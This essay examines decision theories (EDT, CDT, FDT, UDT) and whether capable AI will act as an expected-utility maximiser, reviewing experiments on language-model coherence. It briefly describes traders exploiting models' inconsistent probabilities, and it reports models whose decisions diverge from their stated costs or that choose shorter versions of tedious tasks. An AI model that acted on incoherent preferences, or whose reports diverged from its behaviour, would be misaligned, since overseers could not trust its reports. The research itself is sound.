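# Should the decision theory that highly capable agents would adopt guide the study of advanced AI?

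## What is a decision theory, and what is the dispute about?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options whose outcomes are uncertain. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and philosophers have mostly treated it as an account of what makes a person's choices rational. Some AI researchers argue that very capable AI systems will come close to ideal rational choice, that one decision theory describes this ideal, and that anyone who studies or builds such systems should therefore work from that theory. Most of these researchers have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.

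Some critics think nobody has defined the ideal, some think real AI systems will look nothing like it, and some think MIRI has picked the wrong theory. These objections are hard to judge without knowing what the rival theories recommend. In nearly all cases, they recommend the same action.

### Expected utility

Under each of the competing decision theories, an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it, and its probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent thinks it is. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

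The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons badly about whether to study for an exam. He thinks studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Suppose passing is worth 100 to him, the effort of an evening's studying is worth −10, and that evening raises his chance of passing from 40% to 90%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

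In general, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of each, and Σ means "add these up". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the main decision theories as rival readings of the word "if" in that formula. The student's case does not separate them, because studying causes a pass and is also evidence of one. Other cases do.

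### Four ways to suppose an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as "given that". Choose the act that, once you learn you have taken it, leads you to expect the best outcome:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is ordinary conditional probability, the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. To suppose an act, the agent adds to its present beliefs only that it has done a. It keeps every correlation it believes in between a and o, whether or not a influences o. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads should think heads more likely on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second. EDT treats an agent's own acts as evidence in the same way.

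Causal decision theory (CDT) throws that sort of evidence out. Choose the act that you can expect to cause the best outcome:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His method is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, erase the arrows that lead into the act, set the act to a, and recompute only what the act can influence. Everything else, including the whole past, stays fixed. The philosopher David Lewis wrote an earlier version in 1981 as Σ P(K) × U(K and a), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. P(K) does not contain a, so the probability of K is the same whichever act the agent chooses.

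Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online primer, uses the Kennedy assassination to illustrate the contrast. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that somebody else did. But if Oswald had decided not to shoot, Kennedy would probably have lived, because a change in Oswald's decision gives us no reason to think there would have been a second gunman.

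The standard example in CDT's favour is the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent following EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An agent following CDT smokes, because smoking can't change whether it has the lesion. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the case as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, and to a statistician it is a textbook example of confounding. Some defenders of EDT dispute the case, arguing that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, so a careful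 follower of EDT smokes too.

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the method of CDT and moves the point of intervention. Choose as if fixing the output of your decision function everywhere that anything computes that function. A decision function is the whole rule that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a sum. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, yet anyone who supposes that the sum came to something other than 7336 has to change both displays. In the formula, the agent intervenes on the function's output and leaves its bodily movement to follow:

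FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

P stands for the agent's beliefs, x for what it has observed, and G for a map of what depends on what, both logically and causally. When the agent supposes a different act, it also supposes changes in whatever depends on the function's output, such as a copy's behaviour or a forecast made by working through the same function, and holds everything else fixed. A lesion doesn't compute the function, so it stays fixed, and an agent following FDT smokes. Suppositions about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output are called logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is still no satisfactory general account of them.

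Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a close and slightly older relative. Wei Dai sketched it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong that puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code. The theory needs the idea of a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. UDT tells the agent to follow the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

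UDT: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world (strictly, of the programs that the agent thinks might make up the world) and M(f, E) is the probability of that history on the supposition that the agent's algorithm implements f. The agent works out the best f once. After that, whatever it sees, it looks up what f prescribes. So UDT holds fixed the odds the agent started with. An observation tells the agent which line of the policy to carry out, and it never reduces the weight of histories in which the agent would have seen something else.

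Dai's first example shows how strange UDT's recommendations can be. A fair coin lands heads, and a flawless predictor asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on heads. An agent that updates on what it sees keeps its money, because there is nothing left to win. An agent following UDT pays, because it compares the policies by their expected value before the toss. Paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, which is $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing.

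LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* uses a small example to give a reason for weighing whole policies instead of single acts. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen on the other result, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that weighs single choices may choose $10 if it expects its other self to choose $10. An agent that weighs policies compares four pairs of choices, worth $10, $20, $0 and $0, and takes the $20. Dai's original formula had this fault, and McAllister's formula for policies includes Dai's later repair.

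Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, so most arguments for or against FDT also apply to UDT. The two theories differ on how the agent should work out what would happen if it adopted a given policy. FDT uses a diagram, much as CDT does, while Dai's UDT is closer to EDT and conditions on the policy as a logical fact.

### Newcomb's problem

These distinctions matter only when a choice correlates with something it does not cause. The main examples are Newcomb-like problems, in which the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent will do or on what similar agents do. They are named after the physicist William Newcomb, whose puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

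An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time has already predicted what the agent will do and left. Before leaving, she put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected one-boxing.

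| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following EDT would one-box, because choosing one box is strong evidence that the box is full. If the agent one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. The expected payoff of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

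An agent following CDT reasons that the box is already full or already empty, so its choice cannot change the probability, p, that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore $1,000 better whatever the prediction was. But the predictor could follow this reasoning too, so she has usually left the box empty, and the agent usually gets only $1,000.

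An agent following FDT calculates the same expected payoffs as one following EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but for a different reason. If the predictor made her forecast by computing the agent's own decision function, then supposing that the function returns "one box" means supposing that she predicted one box too, allowing for her 1% error rate. The calculation depends on that condition. A predictor who relied on age, school grades and birthplace might do much better than chance without computing anything like the agent's function. By FDT's own standards, her forecast seems merely correlated with the agent's choice, like the lesion, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes.

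Such a predictor is more realistic than the 99% one, and the same calculation shows that EDT favours one-boxing as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%. The statistician Radford Neal makes use of this low threshold. His *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) describes set-ups that need only present-day technology and ordinary statistical patterns, and argues that taking both boxes is rational in them. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a participant cannot tell whether he is the real person or the simulated one, and his choice may determine whether the box is filled. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. On this account CDT gives the right answer in every version and the best-known objection to it no longer applies, though Neal grants that some readers will say the simulation story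 breaks the rules of the puzzle.

### Playing against a copy

The other standard case needs no predictor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine two identical deterministic agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each knows the other is identical. Each must cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. The agent's own payoffs are these:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
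|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent following CDT assigns a probability p to the copy cooperating and holds it fixed when comparing its options, since neither agent can influence the other. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

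An agent following FDT rules out two of the four cells, because both players compute the same function and so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates purely out of self-interest. Soares and Fallenstein give the same reasoning under the name UDT. EDT also recommends cooperation, because an agent that learns it has cooperated also learns that its copy has.

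Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is still prudent when the opponent is an imperfect copy that makes the same move 90% of the time. The arithmetic supports this. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth more as long as the opponent makes the same move more than 75% of the time.

Defenders of CDT have known about this case for decades and mostly accept the result. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperating with a psychological twin is "auspicious but not efficacious". Lewis argued in 1979 that the twin's dilemma is Newcomb's problem, with the other player's move as the opaque box, so a philosopher who two-boxes ought to defect as well. This may matter little for humans, who rarely face copies of themselves. Software is easier to copy, and Soares and Fallenstein add that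 an AI system's own programmers might know its workings well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy, which is more than a Newcomb-like problem requires.

### The argument about AI

MIRI's researchers draw a lesson about AI from cases like these. Pieced together from their papers, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. As agents become more capable, they approach ideal rationality.
2. One decision theory describes that ideal.
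3. That theory is FDT, or something close to it.
4. So the theory should guide the study of powerful AI, including what researchers expect such systems to do.
5. It should also guide how developers design them.

Most of this argument comes from the MIRI papers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for step 3 and expect that limited agents who only approximate a theory will share its strengths and weaknesses. Soares and Fallenstein argue that developers need a formal account of good decisions before they can put much trust in a practical shortcut.

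Some philosophers criticise Step 1 because they doubt that capable agents must maximise expected utility. Much of the field starts from the opposite view. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adopts the standard assumption in machine learning and AI safety that an instrumentally rational agent maximises expected utility. But this assumption is about what rationality is, and it leaves open whether capable systems will be rational.

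Step 2 fails if the ideal has no definite content. Sceptics can cite MIRI's own researchers on this point, since Soares and Fallenstein concede that there may be no satisfactory way to reason about logical counterfactuals. Agreement on some other ideal isn't close either. Sjölander finds no consensus after decades of debate between CDT and EDT, and proposes another theory.

Step 3 is the most disputed. Causal decision theorists such as Neal reject it, as does the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and that most people who take both leave with $1,000, but he still holds that taking both is the rational choice. Step 3 also faces opposition from the evidential side. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*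 (2025), a framework for AI agents that learn among other agents, builds on EDT because, it argues, an agent's decision happens inside the world and should not be treated as an intervention from outside. Like FDT, the framework deals with agents that resemble one another, but it does not use logical counterfactuals.

Someone could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. Some people doubt step 4 because they expect trained systems to bear little resemblance to any idealised chooser. Others doubt step 5 because they think developers should want something other than ideal rationality from a machine.

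### Norm, prediction and design

People on both sides of this dispute often misunderstand one another because a decision theory can serve three purposes: as a norm for what is rational, a prediction of what capable agents will do, or a design for what developers should build. Steps 2 and 3 are about the norm, steps 1 and 4 are mostly about prediction, and step 5 is about design. Philosophers draw a related distinction between a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes a decision rational, and a decision procedure, which is how an agent reaches a decision.

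A theory can do well as a norm and badly as a design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may say that a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and also that the act of one-boxing is irrational. These claims are consistent because the disposition causes the predictor to fill the box and the act does not. A developer who accepts CDT as the norm might therefore build a machine that one-boxes, for causal reasons. Timing also matters in the copy case. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that someone who can rewrite one of the two programs after the copying should make it defect. But someone who writes the program before the copying should make it cooperate.

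A correct norm may also fail to predict behaviour. Arbital, which argues for FDT and its relatives, notes that FDT does not always describe human behaviour well, and it may not describe machines any better. Soares and Fallenstein, of MIRI itself, argue that an agent which starts out with CDT and can rewrite its own code would abandon CDT, but would not by default arrive at a theory they consider satisfactory. This is the most awkward point for step 4 because, if they are right, FDT could be the correct norm and still be a poor forecast of what very capable agents do. They see it as a reason to press on with step 5, since developers would have to supply the right theory to a system that will not find it by itself.

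## Would highly capable agents behave like expected-utility maximisers?

A decision theory can forecast what advanced AI will do only if advanced AI follows one. People usually expect this because an agent with inconsistent preferences needlessly gives up things it values, and a very capable agent won't. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version of this argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it. If the argument works, we can know something important about a machine before it is built, without knowing anything about its internal workings.

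### The exploitation argument

The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Take an agent that has preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If its preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, it behaves as if it had a utility function and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility. The axioms are these:

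- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C to a gamble that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C.

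The theorem is about choices, so a system could satisfy the axioms without calculating expected utilities or having a utility function in its code.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) sets out the rest of the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. An agent that violates an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and accepting a sure loss is incompetent, so advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way. It will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if maximising expected utility. Bales adds the often unstated premise that knowing this would help us predict what the AI will do.

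Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The simplest one works against an agent whose preferences go round in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a carrot and a carrot to an apple, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with an apple and $100.

| Trade | Fruit or vegetable afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 to swap the apple for a carrot | Carrot | $99 |
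| Pays $1 to swap the carrot for a banana | Banana | $98 |
| Pays $1 to swap the banana for an apple | Apple | $97 |

The agent liked every trade, but it now has what it started with, less $3. After 33 rounds it has an apple and $1. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence might refuse the first trade, but philosophers have also devised money pumps for agents that plan ahead.

Violating independence can also expose someone to a money pump. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first choice with a 25% chance of getting to play, so independence rules this pattern out. Suppose someone with these preferences has a ticket that pays $3,000 if a gate opens, which happens a quarter of the time. They will pay $1 to swap it for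 a ticket that gives them an 80% chance of $4,000 if the gate opens. If the gate stays shut, they end up $1 worse off than if they had kept the original ticket. If it opens, they now prefer the sure $3,000 and pay another $1 to swap back, which leaves them $2 worse off.

### Continuity and completeness

Nobody has built a money pump against an agent that violates continuity, so Bales thinks the claim about exploitability is false, or at least unsupported. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1%, and so on forever. That is odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed.

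It isn't obvious that a capable AI would avoid behaving like this. Bales imagines a system that treats suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A con artist could offer it infinite value for £100. But the system should accept only if this were the best way to spend £100 in pursuit of infinite value, and it probably wouldn't be.

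The failure of continuity is only a modest problem. Mathematicians have models of agents whose preferences violate continuity, and Bales suggests that researchers could also keep it as a simplifying assumption.

Completeness matters more. In a 2023 forum post, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can have incomplete preferences and never accept a sure loss. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Kyoto. An indifferent agent would take whichever trip came with an extra dollar, but this agent also has no preference between Kyoto and Rome minus a dollar, though it prefers Rome to Rome minus a dollar. A trader offers it Kyoto in exchange for Rome, and then Rome minus a dollar in exchange for Kyoto. The agent has no objection to either swap, but if it accepts both, it loses a dollar for nothing.

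Thornley answers that the agent needn't accept both trades. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Rome, it refuses Rome minus a dollar and goes to Kyoto. The rule never makes it act against a preference, because it had no preference between Kyoto and Rome minus a dollar.

The best reply is that, from the outside, this agent can look like an expected-utility maximiser. It gave up Rome for Kyoto and then refused Rome minus a dollar, but an agent with complete preferences that liked the two trips equally could have done the same. As the first agent turns down more options, it fills in more of the gaps in its preferences, and an observer can fit a utility function to its choices. Bales draws a similar distinction. He says he wants to model how AI will behave, whereas Thornley asks whether AI will really decide by maximising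 expected utility. Bales suspects that the pump against incomplete preferences succeeds for his own purpose, but he doesn't develop the point.

This reply supports the argument less than it appears to, because the way the agent fills its gaps depends on the order in which the offers arrive. If it had started with Kyoto, it might have ended up in Rome. The argument was supposed to give us predictions, but nobody could have used the utility function that fits the agent's choices afterwards to predict where it would go.

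### Would a capable agent bother to be consistent?

Bales doubts that a capable AI would avoid every money pump, even if there were one for each axiom. He grants that there will be pressure against exploitable behaviour, since developers will work hard to make their systems competent, the market will favour competent systems, and AI systems will help to improve their successors. But he doubts that this pressure will be enough to eliminate such behaviour.

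Companies face fierce competition too, and many of their boards still decide by majority vote. This can give a board the same circular preferences as the agent with the apple, since two of three directors may prefer X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X. Greater intelligence may not bring agents closer to satisfying the axioms either. Humans violate them, while many other animals come close to satisfying them, perhaps because an agent with richer preferences has more chances to contradict itself.

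Bales also thinks there is less to gain from consistency than it seems. An agent with inconsistent preferences can be money-pumped only by someone who knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. If an agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, nobody without the mineral can exploit them. Even a perfectly consistent agent is still vulnerable to lies, threats and traders who know more than it does, which is how people usually take advantage of each other. A developer might protect an AI better by teaching it finance than by making its preferences consistent.

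Consistency also has drawbacks. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, though an approximation may be feasible. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the circle might pay to get A instead of C. The original prefers C to A, so it would think the successor had paid for a worse outcome.

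The comparison with boards is one of the weaker points. Bales himself calls it "handwavey", and boards have a reason to vote by majority, since directors want a share of the power, that doesn't apply to a developer deciding what to do about an AI's circular preferences. An AI may also face much more determined exploitation than a board does. Bales mentions that an adversary might get hold of its source code, and anyone with a private copy could take their time searching it for exploitable preferences. The point about the computation required is harder to answer, because competition can't make an intractable calculation tractable.

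Bales settles on the weaker claim that pressure to be competent will bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often face and in which someone might really exploit them. This seems right, but it leaves open how close they will get.

A commenter on the forum post that announced the paper defends the argument in a different way. A poor chess player may have no better model of a good player than to expect good moves, however messy the good player's thinking is. Similarly, people who can't find the flaws in an AI may do best to treat it as a maximiser. But the poor chess player knows that the opponent is trying to win, while people may not know what an AI is trying to achieve.

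### Any behaviour maximises something

If we don't know what an agent is trying to do, then learning that it maximises expected utility tells us nothing. Take any behaviour you like, however stupid. For every complete history of the world h, define

U(h) = 1 if the agent always does in h what it is in fact disposed to do, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent maximises the expected value of U, and so would a broken toaster.

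The same trick works on the agent that paid $3 to get its apple back. Perhaps it wanted a carrot at one o'clock, a banana at two and an apple at three, and was happy to pay $1 each time. Then its preferences aren't circular, and nobody has exploited it. To call it irrational, we have to assume that the time of day doesn't matter to it. That assumption about what the agent cares about is plausible for fruit, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

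Bales concludes that the argument needs limits on which utility functions an AI could have. These limits might come from studying how developers train present systems, or from arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. Either would be a substantive claim about AI, and the exploitation argument was attractive because it seemed to need almost no such claims. Bales thinks it would go a little too far to say that we wouldn't need expected utility theory once we knew that much about an AI's goals. He would use it as one model among several, along with looser ideas of goal-directedness, game theory for dealings between AIs and people, and perhaps models of the mind from cognitive science. He expects each of them to miss something.

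Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who pressed the triviality problem in a 2018 post, accepts part of the exploitation argument. He agrees that more advanced systems should be harder to money-pump, and that some utility function is more likely to describe them. But he denies that this function must be simple, or that the system must work by computing the expected utility of every possible action and taking the highest. Shah would be extremely surprised if a powerful AI, told to make paperclips, acted to maximise the number of paperclips at the end of the universe. That AI is the stock example of a dangerous maximiser, but coherence is no more reason to expect it than to expect an AI with a complex utility function that reflects a good deal of human common sense.

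Coherence doesn't guarantee common sense either. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) argues that developers should use the axioms to test and train AI models, partly because this doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers. But he stresses that a model could pass every such test and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### Tests on language models

We can test the argument on language models. They differ a lot in ability, so we can check both whether they satisfy the axioms and whether more capable models come closer to satisfying them.

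An early result gave some support to the exploitation argument. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a horse. Larger models were less likely to have circular preferences (the probability was below 1% in the largest), and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

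In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice, swapping the options the second time, and counted a changed answer as a failure. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch from the sure $20 to the gamble only once. For independence, they mixed the same third outcome into both options and checked whether the preference flipped. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes.

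These scores need careful interpretation because Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise money in the tests of continuity and independence, so a model could do well by following instructions and calculating correctly. But a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, also came close to maximising expected payoff in later tasks without being told to. Its behaviour was easy to change, though, and when prompted to act afraid, it turned down nearly every gamble.

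Reasoning also made a large difference in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles and compared their choices with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated with that agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the difference. Larger models were also generally closer to the payoff maximiser. However, the experiment tested only one utility function, and a risk-averse agent could do badly on it while being coherent.

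The results are worse for moral choices, which, unlike gambles with stated odds, usually have no answer that a model can calculate. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. Each model worked through 12 sets of pairs, 60 sets in all, with reasoning turned off. In 36 sets the answers fitted a single ranking, if a model only had to choose the option that the ranking implied at least half the time. When it had to do so at least 90% of the time, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the model failed to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

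The same experiment gives a reason to distrust some of the findings that models have coherent preferences. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across its 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking of moral values, and the ranking was nearly the same for all four. For three of them, it matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. The averaging had created the coherence, and anyone who pools a model's answers across wordings or orders before looking for circular preferences could be misled in the same way.

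Beliefs can be incoherent too. For beliefs, the counterpart of a money pump is a Dutch book, a set of bets, at odds the agent accepts, that loses it money whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when its probabilities are consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used his theorem to test 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked each model, in separate sessions, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one bad case the answers were 40% for one range, 38.33% for the next, and 81.67% for the two together. The last figure should be the sum of the first two, 78.33%. A trader could buy bets on the two narrow ranges from the model, sell it a bet on the wide one, and keep the difference.

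The profit a trader could guarantee ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer 95% of the time when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, so its mistakes weren't mostly random. Irrelevant remarks from the user made its answers less coherent. Mentioning having had coffee that morning had some effect, and mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% had a much larger one. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, where the model could make its answers fit together.

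Andrews reports that in 2025 Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps that exploited language models' circular preferences and Dutch books that exploited their inconsistent probabilities.

An agent could have sensible beliefs and sensible preferences and still not combine them when deciding what to do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, looked for this in medical diagnosis. They asked four models for the probability that a patient was ill, and asked separately whether the model would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If a model bases its decision on the probability it states, then once we know that probability, learning whether the patient was really ill won't help us predict the decision. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though many of the failures were small. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions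 of the model's decision by between 0% and 23%.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), the same team then inferred models' goals from their decisions. They used each model's decisions and stated probabilities to estimate the penalty it seemed to assign to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Then they counted how often its decisions were the best ones under those estimated penalties, and how often they were the best ones under the penalties the model reported.

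| Model | Decisions that fit the estimated costs | The same, when the prompt includes the model's own probability | Decisions that fit the costs the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 54.8% |

So a utility function describes most of these decisions, but it differs from the models' stated one. The first column may also overstate how closely the models resemble expected-utility maximisers. In some settings they deferred almost every time, and it is easy to find a utility function for an agent that always does the same thing.

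Given this gap between reports and behaviour, it makes sense to watch what models do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 had similar preferences. They picked the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

### Does coherence rise with capability?

Several results suggest that more capable models are more coherent. Larger models have fewer circular preferences, reasoning models satisfy more of the axioms, and Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the coherence and accuracy of models' forecasts.

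Other results don't fit so well. The most coherent forecaster in Andrews and Sarkar's test was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, ahead of much newer and stronger ones. In *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of forecasting bias, Anthropic's large Opus 4.6 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone, while the much smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time. But on questions where a probability should only rise or only fall as some factor increases, both models got the direction wrong about 29% of the time. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's overall probability of illness agreed with the probabilities it gave for different kinds of patient, and no model was consistently best.

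Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, go further and argue that more capable AI may fail in less coherent ways. They split a model's errors into bias, where it makes the same mistake every time, and variance, where its mistakes differ between attempts. They define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. This share grew as models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini reasoned for longer. In the Qwen3 family, bigger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisier.

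This is a different kind of incoherence, and its importance is easy to overstate. A model that used to make the same mistake a hundred times and now makes five unrelated ones has improved a lot, even though it is less coherent by this measure. It may not have violated any of the axioms. Still, the finding counts against the picture of a capable AI that pursues one fixed goal through every step of a long task.

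Judging by the evidence as a whole, models probably become coherent where training rewards it. They do well on gambles with stated odds, which resemble the mathematics problems that developers train them on. They do much worse at giving consistent answers to different people in separate conversations, which developers have had little reason to reward. Bales expects something like this, since any pressure towards coherence acts on an AI in its training environment. Andrews and Sarkar think that training could fix much of the problem with forecasts. If so, future models may become more coherent because developers decided to make them so, which is less inevitable than the process the exploitation argument describes.

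### Coherent agents can follow different theories

Even if future models satisfied every axiom, we wouldn't know which decision theory they followed. Bales sets aside the dispute between EDT and CDT in a footnote, as largely independent of his subject, and he is right to do so for his purposes.

The axioms are about preferences between lotteries, and a decision theory determines which lottery an agent takes each act to be. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following EDT treats taking one box as a 99% chance of $1,000,000. An agent following CDT that thinks the box is as likely full as empty treats the same act as a 50% chance of $1,000,000, and treats taking both boxes as that chance plus a certain $1,000. The first agent takes one box and the second takes both, yet neither has circular preferences, and they could have the same utility function and so rank every lottery in the same order. An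 agent following FDT could share that ranking too. Since agents following CDT, EDT and FDT all maximise expected utility, evidence that an agent does so doesn't show which of these theories it follows.

UDT weakens the exploitation argument. The money pump against violations of independence worked because the ticket holder decided again once the gate had opened. An agent that chose its whole policy beforehand and stuck to it would keep its 80% chance of $4,000, so it would violate independence without ever suffering a sure loss. Bales mentions a suggestion by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that the exploitation argument fails for anyone who adopts a certain rival to both EDT and CDT, and this is one way that could happen. UDT as Dai and McAllister define it does maximise expected utility, but the threat of this money pump gives agents that follow UDT no reason to do so.

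## Which decision theory would a self-modifying agent choose for itself?

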